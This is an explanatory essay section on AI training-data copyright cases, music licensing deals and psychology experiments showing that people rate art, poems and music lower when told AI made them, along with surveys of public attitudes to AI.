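The settlement covers 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of books downloaded. Many of the other files were probably duplicates, but the settlement also excluded books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in northern California, noted in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April. The owners of only 1,802 works had opted out, which suggests that most preferred about $3,000 per work to the risk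 of a trial.

Authors who accepted the settlement money gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but kept any claims over Claude's output or over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic has stated that it did not train any commercially released model on any part of the two pirate collections. If that is correct, the authors received a record sum for books that were not used to train the commercial models they were worried about.

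The settlement took effect on 20 August 2026 because the only appeals concerned lawyers' fees (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *The Bartz settlement is in the books*, 2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced a first instalment of about 70% for the week of 23 November. According to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026), it was $2,203.56 per work, which implies a total of about $3,150. For a traditionally published book, the author and publisher split the money equally by default, so the author gets about $1,575.

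A settlement creates no precedent, so other courts do not have to treat this one as setting a price for training. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind them either, but it was bad news for authors who want AI companies to get their consent. Under his reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a novel can train on it without asking the novelist.

### Where the other cases stand

American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. By March 2026, people had reportedly brought more than 70 AI copyright cases in the United States, most of them involving a fair use defence.

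Copyright owners won an important case in September, when a US federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence for AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Ross Intelligence had copied summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters to build a rival legal search tool. Creators make a similar complaint, that AI companies use their work to build competing products. But Ross's tool found existing text and did not write anything new, so AI companies can argue that the decision doesn't apply to chatbots or music generators.

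In its reply to a second lawsuit by record labels, which concerns another 60,202 recordings, Suno acknowledged that it built its models from millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading program. It argues that this was fair use (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). On 30 October 2026, it asked the court to pause that lawsuit until a judge has decided the fair-use question in the labels' first one (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). In Europe, Suno has already lost to GEMA, the German royalty society (Green, *Humans 1, AI 0*, 2026).

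Artists and photographers have won less. The picture agency Getty Images lost most of its British case against Stability AI in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. The High Court then decided that the finished model was not an illegal copy because it does not store Getty's pictures. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a company could train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without the training infringing British copyright. The illustrators' American case, which is more directly about training, has not yet had its main hearing.

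### Who gets the money from music licences

Music companies have started to license their music to AI companies. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and licensed its music for a new service, and Warner made a similar deal with Udio in November. Both labels insisted on a "walled garden", in which users can make songs but cannot take them elsewhere. Udio switched off downloads and gave its users 48 hours to save their existing songs. Later in November, Warner also settled with Suno, but let Suno's users keep downloading songs.

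The companies pay the labels and music publishers, who usually control the rights. A musician's share then depends on a contract that may be decades old. If a label earned €1,000 from a singer's recordings and the contract gave the singer 20%, the singer would be due €200. But the label might keep that too until it had recovered the album advance. A violinist who played on the recording for a flat fee might get none of the €1,000.

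In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians, which campaigned against "canned music" in 1930, sued Universal and Warner over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

Later that month, 29 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers complained that the music companies were making deals without consulting the people whose work they licensed. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports that some musicians had learned by letter that their work was already part of an AI agreement. The organisations asked for consent, fair pay and openness about the terms, according to AI Musicpreneur (2026), which counts 31 of them. Warner had promised that artists would decide whether their names and voices appear in AI songs, but that is a separate decision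 from whether a model trains on their recordings, which can be legally licensed without any musician's agreement.

### Whether licensed models satisfy creators

If creators objected only to the lack of consent, they should welcome models trained entirely on data used with permission. The best-known attempt at such a model is Adobe Firefly, released in March 2023. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on pictures from its own stock-image site, openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. It later paid the site's contributors a bonus.

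Firefly's reception was mixed. Some contributors objected that they had uploaded their pictures to sell them, and had never understood the general terms as permission to train a competitor. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training pictures came from AI generators, including Midjourney, which artists were already suing. Two months later, a change to Adobe's terms made many customers fear that the company would train on their private files. Adobe denied this and rewrote the terms. Many designers use Firefly, but not necessarily because of the licensing, since the tool is built into Photoshop, which they already pay for.

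Firefly is therefore an imperfect test. Its critics could still say that nobody had properly asked them, and the complaint about Midjourney pictures was also about consent. But contributors also disliked competing with Firefly's pictures on the site where they sold their own, and asking them properly would not have changed that.

Suno's use of licensed music is too recent to be much of a test of licensing. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Suno was training on licensed recordings under the Warner deal. Days later, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports, Universal and Sony were arguing in a new lawsuit that Suno had found a roundabout way to train its latest models on unlicensed music. If the two labels are right, those models can't be used to judge licensing at all.

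The "Say No To Suno" letter came three months after the Warner deal. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes how campaigners flew the same slogan over an investors' conference in California in June 2026. The protesters still had a complaint about consent after the deal, because Suno continued to offer models built on unlicensed recordings and Universal and Sony had not licensed it.

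The walled gardens are better evidence that permission isn't enough. Universal was willing to license its music for training only if the resulting songs stayed on Udio. Michael Nash, a Universal executive, explained that AI songs released on Spotify or Apple Music would compete with the artists whose work had helped make them. Universal had the consent and payment it wanted and still worried about competition, and although it was protecting its own revenue, songwriters have the same reason to worry.

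Consent is part of the objection, but probably not all of it. Researchers could measure how much it matters by showing illustrators the same image generator with different descriptions of its training data. One group would read that the company had copied pictures from the web, a second that every artist had agreed, and a third that every artist had agreed and been paid. Hostility would probably fall from the first group to the third, but it would be unlikely to disappear among illustrators who expect the tool to take their clients.

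### Whether a model learns as a person does

AI companies and their defenders reply that every artist learns from other people's work. A student can spend years copying museum drawings and then sell pictures that show their influence, without asking or paying anyone. Alsup accepted a version of this comparison, and said the authors' fear of competing books was like complaining that schools teach children to write well. Some countries also permit training by law. Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions for analysing data, under certain conditions, and the European Union allows such analysis for commercial purposes unless the rights holder has opted out.

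Creators answer that a student and a model differ in scale. A student needs years to learn a style and can then paint only so many pictures. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden*, Suno's users make seven million tracks a day, enough to fill a catalogue of 100 million songs in about two weeks. That same week, Vince Chhabria, another judge in Alsup's court, rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in a case authors had brought against Meta. He thought a product able to generate endless competing books could harm the market in a way that no class of pupils could. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had given him too little evidence of such harm.

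Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team at Stability AI, resigned in November 2023 because the company considered training on copyrighted work to be fair use. He argued that generative models can make works that compete with the ones they were trained on, and that a fair use decision is supposed to take that competition into account.

The argument from scale is a good answer to the comparison with students, but it ties the complaint about training more closely to lost work. A photograph of a mushroom can help train an app that identifies fungi or one that generates pictures of them. A photographer who gave permission for neither would probably mind the second much more, because only the second makes pictures that somebody might buy instead. For creators who think this way, the training is wrong largely because of what the model does afterwards. Others believe that they should control their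 work whatever a company does with it, and no evidence about sales would change their minds. The artists who told Lovato and colleagues that they needed no money but did not want companies to profit seem to fall between these two groups.

### Why the issue weighs less with chatbot users

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a lasagne recipe gets the full benefit of the answer and isn't harmed by the training without permission behind it. Some food writers may be harmed, but the user can't tell which ones because the recipe doesn't name them. Many users' own reviews and forum posts were also taken for training, but they lose little because hardly any of them hoped to sell that writing.

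Even a user who sides with the food writers has little reason to stop using AI apps. One person leaving makes no difference to a company with 1.2 billion weekly users, and the models have already learned from the recipes. Nor can one user arrange for creators to be paid, though paying them might not cost users much. If OpenAI spent $5 billion a year on licences and passed on the full cost, it would come to about $4 a year for each weekly user.

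Public support for the creators' demands may therefore be broad but weak. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to the British parliament, asked for a law that would make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Some time after the government replied in August 2026, it had 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of the number needed for parliament to consider a debate. Most petitions get few signatures, so this one proves little about public opinion. But it suggests that few people outside the creative professions have yet acted on an issue that thousands of musicians and writers have campaigned on.

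## Why people rate the same work lower when told that AI made it

Few people outside the creative professions have campaigned over training data, but many think less of a picture or a poem when they hear that AI made it. Psychologists have been measuring this effect since at least 2017. In most experiments, the AI label slightly reduces how much people like a work and reduces their estimates of its sale price by more.

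### How researchers isolate the label

Researchers show two groups of people the same picture, labeled "human-created" for one group and "AI-created" for the other. If they compared paintings with AI pictures instead, they could not tell whether people were reacting to the pictures or to their origin. They assign the labels at random, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. If 50 people give a landscape an average of 5.2 out of 7 with the human label, and 50 others give it 4.9 with the AI label, the label effect is 0.3 points.

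Studies use different scales, so psychologists usually divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. They call the result d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed 149 people 30 AI-generated pictures. About half were falsely labelled as human-made, and which ones varied from person to person. People rated pictures higher when they had the human label. The difference was small for liking (d = 0.17) and beauty (0.22), and larger for how profound the picture seemed (0.47) and how much money it was worth (0.61).

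*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) begins with a similar experiment on 119 people. Half of the 28 pictures were lesser-known paintings by artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and the other half were AI images in the same styles. The labels did not depend on who or what had made the picture. Participants rated pictures lower when they were labelled as AI-made, with a d of 0.25 for liking, 0.48 for skill and 0.57 for how expensive the picture seemed. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the AI images from the paintings without the labels.

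The two teams calculated d differently, but their published results can be made comparable. If people's reactions follow a bell curve, the results also show what share of people gave higher average ratings to the pictures labeled as human-made. That share would be 50% if the label made no difference.

| Rating | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 59% | 60% |
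| Beauty | 61% | Not asked |
| Profundity | 74% | Not asked |
| Skill | Not asked | 68% |
| Price | 79% | 72% |

The two studies found very similar effects on liking, and in both, about 40% of people leaned towards the pictures labelled as AI, possibly just by chance. The effect on price is much stronger. In later experiments by Horton and colleagues, the AI label reduced the estimated price by about a quarter in one case and 62% in another. But a lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean a lower opinion of the picture, because someone who likes both equally can sensibly guess that the AI one would sell for less, since anybody can make another in seconds.

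*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found the same preference for work labeled as human-made in four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants thought an artwork was less creative and felt less awe when they believed AI had made it.

The size of the effect depends partly on whether people see both human and AI labels. When Horton and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of label, or none, the AI label still reduced ratings of skill and price, but it no longer clearly affected how colourful or complex the pictures seemed. Among people who saw only AI labels, 87% still counted the vast majority of the pictures as art.

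Comparison with AI art can also help human artists. Horton and colleagues showed people two paintings in a row, the second always labeled as human-made. People rated the second painting as more creative when the first was labeled as AI-made than when both were labeled as human-made (4.85 against 4.62 in one experiment). A representative sample of Americans reacted the same way. The gain in estimated price was too uncertain to show that illustrators can charge more because AI pictures are common.

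### What people prefer when there is no label

People often like AI work at least as much as human work when nobody tells them which is which. The best-known example is Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. In their first experiment, readers judged whether poems came from ChatGPT or a famous poet, and did slightly worse than chance. They were more likely to think a human had written ChatGPT's poems than the famous poets' poems.

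In the second experiment, 696 other readers rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to Nature Asia, a third of the readers were told that people wrote the poems, a third were told that AI did, and a third were told nothing about the authorship. Those told that AI wrote the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whether or not it was true. Readers who were told nothing preferred the AI poems.

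Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and therefore easier for non-experts to enjoy, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the AI poems more harshly in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both views can be right, because the experiment measured what casual readers enjoy on a first reading, and a T. S. Eliot poem does badly on that test against simpler verse.

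Picture studies have had similar results. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of artworks, one by a person and one by DALL·E 2, and participants more often preferred the AI work. A separate group identified the AI picture more often than chance. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants also liked the AI images more but could not reliably identify them. Results like these show that the label effect isn't simply a reaction to bad pictures, but they don't show that AI makes better art, because they depend on which human works the researchers choose.

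In the largest listening test, the polling firm Ipsos played two AI clips and one human clip to each of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of them could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. The company has a stake in this result because it sells its ability to detect AI music.

The 97% who failed the test probably misjudged at least one of the three clips. The Independent says they failed to pick the human song, but a third of listeners would have picked it by guessing. If listeners couldn't hear any difference and called 80% of all clips human, the share who judged the one human clip and both AI clips correctly would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3%, which matches the result. Most listeners probably assume that a song is human unless something sounds wrong, and AI songs now rarely sound wrong. The test doesn't show that 97% of listeners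 had no ability to tell the difference, because someone who judged two clips correctly would still have failed.

Most participants said they were uncomfortable not being able to tell AI music from human-made music, and support for labeling AI songs was strong.

### What newer studies confirm and limit

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of experiments published between 2017 and September 2024. The AI label had a small effect on feelings such as liking and awe, and on basic impressions such as how colourful a picture seemed. It had a moderate effect on judgements of meaning, creativity and skill. The 2023 studies also found that the label affected liking less than it affected assessments of what the maker achieved.

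But the results varied widely between studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger among older participants, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij also told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an independent artist, which is not how most artists use it. Some of the measured effect may therefore be a reaction to the idea of AI making art on its own.

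The most thorough work on writing is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans. They ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024, and the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they could not reliably remove the effect by varying the stories' style and characters, giving the AI a name and a gender, or having people first read articles about its abilities.

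Better image generators have not removed the effect either. For *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a recent Google model, and kept only those that people could not reliably identify as AI. In a laboratory experiment with 65 people, the average liking was 5.29 out of 7 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label, which is 8% lower. Showing the pictures side by side probably widened the gap. In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested 60 Chinese students, and about 70% liked the pictures with human labels more, by the measure in the table above. These participants were mostly in their early twenties, so the effect still exists among young people, even if it is weaker.

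A reduction of 6% or 8% is modest, and it doesn't always affect what people buy. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, customers bought AI pictures in large numbers despite the labels.

The label effect is also too small and too widely shared to explain creators' hostility by itself. When Horton and colleagues controlled for whether participants had worked in art or technology, the results hardly changed. If creators and their audiences react similarly to the label, something else must explain why almost all of the 378 visual artists disliked generative AI.

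### Effort as a sign of quality

People often judge how good something is by how hard it was to make. In 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues told some readers of a poem that it had taken 4 hours to write and others that it had taken 18. The second group rated it higher. The same habit should lower ratings of AI pictures, because people assume that they took less work. In one of Horton and colleagues' experiments, people guessed that a painting had taken 36 hours when it was labeled as human-made and 18 hours when it was labeled as AI-made.

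Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by inventing an AI model called SuperPainter, which supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. Another 60 students rated pictures labelled "human artist", "ordinary AI" and "SuperPainter". They believed SuperPainter had made more effort than ordinary AI, and they rated its pictures as more creative, beautiful and refined, but they did not like them significantly more. Pictures labelled "human artist" still scored highest on every rating.

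The test is flawed because students also read that SuperPainter had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop, so they may have expected better pictures from an expensive product, regardless of effort. The second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, with 148 people, suggests that perceived effort matters more when people think a human made the work. Each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 0.23 points more liking under the human label, compared with 0.11 under the AI label.

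Appearing to make less effort may hurt a creator's reputation even when it doesn't lower ratings of the work. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* compared people who created something with AI to people who did so with another person. Audiences rated the works about equally, but they thought less of the creators who had used AI and believed those creators had made less effort.

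Other studies found that people also rate the work itself lower when its creator used AI. Horton and colleagues' participants rated a painting by an artist working with AI below a human painting and above an AI one. Readers in experiments by Raj and colleagues rated a story just as harshly when a person had used AI as a tool as when AI had written it alone. McGuire's results may differ because that study compared work made with AI to work by two human partners, so neither kind had a single author. The other results are more relevant to an illustrator who works alone.

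### Art as communication, and authenticity

One explanation is that people rate AI art lower because they treat art as communication. A reader of a poem about grief usually assumes that somebody grieved. If a language model wrote the poem, there may be no such person, and the reader may feel there is nobody to understand.

If this is right, the label should matter most when people look for a meaning, and Wang and colleagues found that it does. They had 126 students rate pictures. One group saw each picture for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and rated it on first impression. The other group had at least five seconds and was told to consider what the picture was intended to mean. The AI label reduced liking by 0.11 points in the hurried group and by 0.45 in the other group. Both groups had to click on the correct label before each picture, so the hurried students had not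 missed it.

A general dislike of AI should have lowered the hurried ratings by more than that. But the instructions asked the second group to think about intention, which may have reminded them that AI has none. Gallery visitors without those instructions might react less strongly.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added a description of about 30 words to each picture. The descriptions mentioned details such as falling snow, distant lights or a sense of longing, but did not mention a creator. Adding them significantly narrowed the gap in liking between the two labels. Some viewers seem to give up looking for meaning in an AI picture unless they get a little help.

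Believing that AI made a work can also make people feel less awe and, as a result, less empathy, according to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*.

Authenticity is a related explanation. In 2012, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom concluded that people value an original painting more than an exact duplicate because they see the original as the result of a unique creative act and because they value the artist's physical contact with it. A forger may work as hard as the original artist, so effort alone can't explain the difference.

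In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings better than perceived effort or emotional depth did. No other cause has as much evidence behind it, but the evidence is partly circular. "Authentic" is close in meaning to "written by a person", so readers who call an AI story less authentic may only be repeating the label. The picture descriptions are better evidence about causes because the researchers changed something other than the label and the gap shrank.

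### Human uniqueness and moral objection

Millet and colleagues propose that people downgrade AI art to defend the belief that creativity belongs only to humans. In their experiments, the AI label lowered ratings more among people who held this belief more firmly. That fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people who think machines can't be creative rate a machine's picture as less creative without feeling any need to defend that belief.

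Zhang and colleagues tried to create the threat. They asked 120 students to choose between pairs of pictures, one supposedly by a company's employees and one by AI. Half of the students read that the company wanted AI to make its artists' work easier. The others read that it planned to replace artists if the AI did well. The second group chose the AI pictures much less often, even when asked which picture was more creative. But they may have done so to protect the artists' jobs rather than because they felt threatened themselves.

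Besides that sort of sympathy, people can have other moral objections. A viewer may rate an AI picture lower because the company trained its model on artists' work without asking. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people already preferred work labeled as human-made in Horton and colleagues' first two experiments, in 2017 and 2018. Stable Diffusion did not exist yet, and hardly anybody outside the field had heard of training data.

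Moral objections may have added to the label effect since then. In studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Bellaiche and colleagues, people with a more favourable attitude to AI showed a smaller label effect. Telling some viewers that the artists had agreed to the use of their work for training would help measure how much moral objections contribute. If the label effect came only from missing effort and intention, it would stay the same.

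The communication account has the best support so far, and effort probably contributes. The evidence on human uniqueness is hard to separate from sympathy for artists. In most of these experiments, few participants made art, so fear for their own jobs is an unlikely cause. *Eyes can tell* makes this point about its own participants.

### What the public says about AI art and music

People are more negative about AI art when asked directly than in the rating experiments. For their Scientific American article *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name their favourite work of art and then imagine that AI had made it with no human involvement. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. These figures probably overstate the label effect, because it is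 easier to reject an imaginary AI version of *The Starry Night* than to dislike a picture one is looking at and enjoying.

The respondents were less strict about people who use AI. When asked whether such people are artists, 13% said yes, 42% said yes if they give the AI significant guidance, 31% said no and 13% were unsure. With 150 respondents, each figure could be off by up to eight points through chance alone. Still, more respondents accepted AI users as artists, with or without that condition, than rejected them, although 81% saw a difference in emotional value between human and AI art.

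Attitudes to AI music became more negative during 2025. The research company Luminate measures net comfort, the share of people comfortable with AI in music minus the share uncomfortable. Michigan Public reports that it fell from −13% in May to −20% in November. About a third of people were indifferent. If that share stayed the same, roughly 27% were comfortable and 40% uncomfortable in May, compared with 23% and 44% in November. The whole change could therefore come from three or four people in every 100 switching from comfortable to uncomfortable.

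The decline was especially noticeable among young listeners, which doesn't fit well with the theory that resistance will fade as younger people replace older ones. De Rooij found a weaker label effect among young people, but that was in older experiments with pictures, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Luminate did not ask people why they had changed their minds. Its analyst Audrey Schomer suggests that musicians' campaigns, tiredness with AI and worries about entry-level jobs may all have contributed.

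Listeners were least comfortable with new AI songs that imitate an existing artist. This looks more like a moral objection than a judgement about effort, since imitating an artist takes no less work than making any other AI song.

A survey of 4,000 British and American consumers found a similar trend for online content. The share who saw generative AI as a negative force in the creator economy rose from 18% in November 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Consumer skepticism of AI in the creator economy is surging*. Billion Dollar Boy, an influencer agency that earns its money from human creators, commissioned the survey.

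Some openly AI-generated acts have reached the Billboard charts. Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, an invented singer, and uses Suno to turn them into R&B recordings. The act signed a record deal reportedly worth millions of dollars. Breaking Rust, an AI country act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025.

These successes are compatible with the surveys. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand purchases can top that chart. A hit needs only a small part of the audience, and if 23% of listeners are comfortable with AI music, that is tens of millions of people in the United States alone. Many of the others may hear a song on the radio or in a playlist without learning how it was made. Xania Monet also has a human author with something to say, a condition many of Béchard and Kreiman's respondents set.

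### How slop turns the label into a warning

Participants in a label experiment have to look at the picture before they rate it, but outside the laboratory, people use labels to decide what to look at. A person with no prejudice against AI may still avoid work labeled as AI-made because so much of it is slop.

Suppose a listener would enjoy 20 out of every 100 new songs by people and 2 out of every 100 new AI songs, and needs a minute to judge each one. Finding an enjoyable song takes 5 minutes on average among the human songs and 50 minutes among the AI songs. The listener can sensibly skip every song with an AI label, even though this means missing the two they would have liked. They now treat the label as a warning about quality, so a careful musician who uses AI loses a listener because of what others have uploaded.

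Effort used to filter out some of the worst material. Somebody who spent a year writing a novel must have believed it was worth the time. A person with a generator can publish 100 songs in a day without listening to any of them, and AI songs now make up more than four in ten uploads on some streaming services. Judging work by effort may be irrational for a viewer who can already see the finished picture, but it makes more sense for a listener choosing among thousands of unknown songs.

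Participants in the experiments can't skip anything, so those studies may understate how much an AI label hurts a work's chances of finding an audience. A song that people would rate 6% lower might lose far more than 6% of its listeners if most of them never press play. The label effect existed before slop did, so slop can at most have strengthened it, and nobody seems to have tested whether seeing a lot of slop does that.

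Béchard and Kreiman think people who complain about slop are often objecting to how impersonal it is. A generated image may reveal little about the person who posted it except that they can write a short prompt, so even a technically perfect picture can be slop in this sense.

### Why the label hardly matters for a recipe

All of these causes depend on the audience caring about the maker. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a lasagne recipe wants a good dinner. The effort behind the recipe matters to them only if it makes the recipe better, and there is no message from another person to interpret.

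The most relevant evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked 102 students to rate practical uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in a transparent resin. Some students saw labels saying that AI or a person had thought of each use, and the labels made no significant difference to how novel or useful the ideas seemed. The usefulness ratings were about five times as likely if the labels had no effect as if they had one, but the novelty ratings were less than twice as likely, which is weak evidence of no effect. The sample was also too small to rule out a slight effect.

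The kind of work seems to matter more here than how people judge it. When Raj and colleagues told readers to assess a story by its coherence and logic, the readers still rated it lower if they believed AI had written it.

Few people mind if AI corrected the grammar in an email about a meeting room, but a letter of condolence is different because the recipient values the time the sender spent on it. AI makes writing more convenient for the sender, but it may disappoint the reader. Bellaiche and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted an email's writer less after hearing that AI had helped draft it.

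*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that readers rated both essays and stories lower when they learned of AI assistance, especially if the AI had generated new content. Most writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to existing text, a kind of help that readers mind less.

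## Whether hostility comes from seeing AI as an image, text or music generator

If an AI label matters for a poem but hardly matters for a recipe, a person's opinion of AI may depend on which use they have in mind. An illustrator who hears "AI" might think of a program that imitates her drawings, while her dentist might think of software that finds cavities in X-rays. They could give opposite answers in a survey about AI even if they agree about both products.

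The framing hypothesis is that people who think of AI mainly as a generator of images, text and music judge the whole technology by its most resented use. It leads to three predictions.

1. People who think first of generated pictures, prose or songs should be more hostile to AI than people who think first of something else.
2. People should accept other uses of AI more readily, even if they are hostile to AI in general.
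3. Describing AI more broadly should improve people's attitudes to it.

Confirming the second prediction alone would only weakly support the hypothesis, because someone can like AI weather forecasts and dislike image generators without confusing the two. Stronger support would also require evidence that thinking of AI-generated pictures lowers people's opinion of everything else called AI.

### What comes to mind first

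In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked American adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. It sorted the answers into categories, including these:

- 29% named chatbots.
- 8% named robots or science fiction.
- 7% named images and videos.
- 6% named generative AI or language models.
- 4% gave a negative view of AI instead of naming a technology.
- 1% named writing and editing, and another 1% named medicine and health care.

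Music did not get a category of its own. The chatbot answers include brand names, and the science fiction answers include films such as *The Terminator*, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*

Based on these figures, the hypothesis can explain only part of the public's pessimism. In the same survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Even if everyone who first thought of images, videos or writing was among them, they would account for only 8 of the 40 points, or a fifth. Adding everyone who named generative AI or language models would bring the total to 14 points, or about a third.

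The 29% who named chatbots are harder to classify, because someone who answers "ChatGPT" may be thinking of a search tool or one that writes students' essays. It seems unlikely that most had essays in mind, since people mostly ask ChatGPT for advice, information and help with their own text. If most did, the hypothesis could explain much more.

Testing the first prediction properly would require comparing the attitudes of people who gave different answers. Pew's published results do not include this comparison, or a breakdown by age or occupation. About 360 respondents named images or videos, enough to detect a large difference from those who named chatbots. Even a large difference would not show whether thinking of AI as an image generator leads to hostility or the reverse, since a person who already hates AI pictures is more likely to think of them.

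Changes in opinion over time are a rougher test. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries before image generators were widely available, and worry was already one of the four main themes in people's feelings about AI. In November 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one.

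The best-known image generators came out between April and August 2022, but they don't seem to have turned the public against AI straight away. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had risen by only one point by December 2022, to 38%. It jumped to 52% over the next eight months, while the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. The release of ChatGPT, about two weeks before the December survey, fits this timing better. Images may still have contributed, because many people first saw a convincing AI image in 2023, such as the fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket.

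### Which tasks people want AI to do

The evidence fits the second prediction better. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults about what role AI should play in particular tasks. Seventy-four per cent wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes and 66% in developing new medicines. The share was 46% for mental health support.

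Support was much lower for some other tasks. Pew Research Center reports that 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, 66% said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% said so about decisions on how to govern the country.

The survey did not include making pictures, stories or music among its tasks, so it cannot show that people resent those uses most. Two of the least popular tasks, religious advice and matchmaking, have nothing to do with art. People may resist AI wherever they want another person's judgement or care, including in art.

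Support for using AI in some tasks varied widely with education. Among adults with a postgraduate degree, 85% wanted AI to play a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those who had not studied beyond high school. But majorities at every level of education rejected AI matchmaking. If education makes people more aware of what AI can do, that awareness seems to increase support for scientific uses without making personal ones acceptable to most people.

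In the same survey, 73% of respondents were willing to let AI help them at least a little in everyday life, even though half were more concerned than excited about its spread.

Creators also distinguish between tasks. Uppbeat's respondents accepted AI for technical help about nine times as often as fully AI-generated content. These surveys don't show whether creators who resent generated pictures also become more hostile to AI captioning and noise removal.

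### The artists who preferred chatbots to image generators

In a small study, *ORIBA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked artists about chatbots and image generators separately. They built a chatbot that plays a character an artist has invented. A user who draws a shy alien, for instance, can ask it about its childhood and get an answer in character. The chatbot describes the character's thoughts and behaviour but makes no pictures.

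Sun and colleagues recruited 14 artists through social media and asked them to rate their attitudes on a five-point scale before they tried the chatbot. Dialogue systems such as ChatGPT averaged 4.07, with scores from 3 to 5. Opinions varied more on image generators such as Midjourney, which averaged 3.07, with scores from 1 to 5. Five of the 14 artists viewed image generators negatively.

The published figures for chatbots best fit two of the 14 artists choosing 3, nine choosing 4 and three choosing 5, which would mean that twelve were positive about chatbots and none were negative. The one-point difference between the averages is imprecise because the sample is so small. If the artists' two ratings were unrelated, the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 1.9 points.

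In a study in which artists talked with a chatbot, one artist objected that image generators use artists' work without permission and often reproduce their styles, but found text-based AI useful. Another was neutral about language models but said her view of AI pictures would not change until questions of authorship were resolved. Some felt generated text did not affect their passion for creating. After the study, seven of the artists made new artworks inspired by their conversations.

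These results support the prediction that artists accept other uses of AI more readily. But they count against the idea that artists judge all AI by its most resented use, because the five who disliked image generators did not dislike chatbots. Their preference may also reflect their trade, since they draw for an audience and an image generator competes with them in a way that a talking alien does not. Novelists might prefer the image generator.

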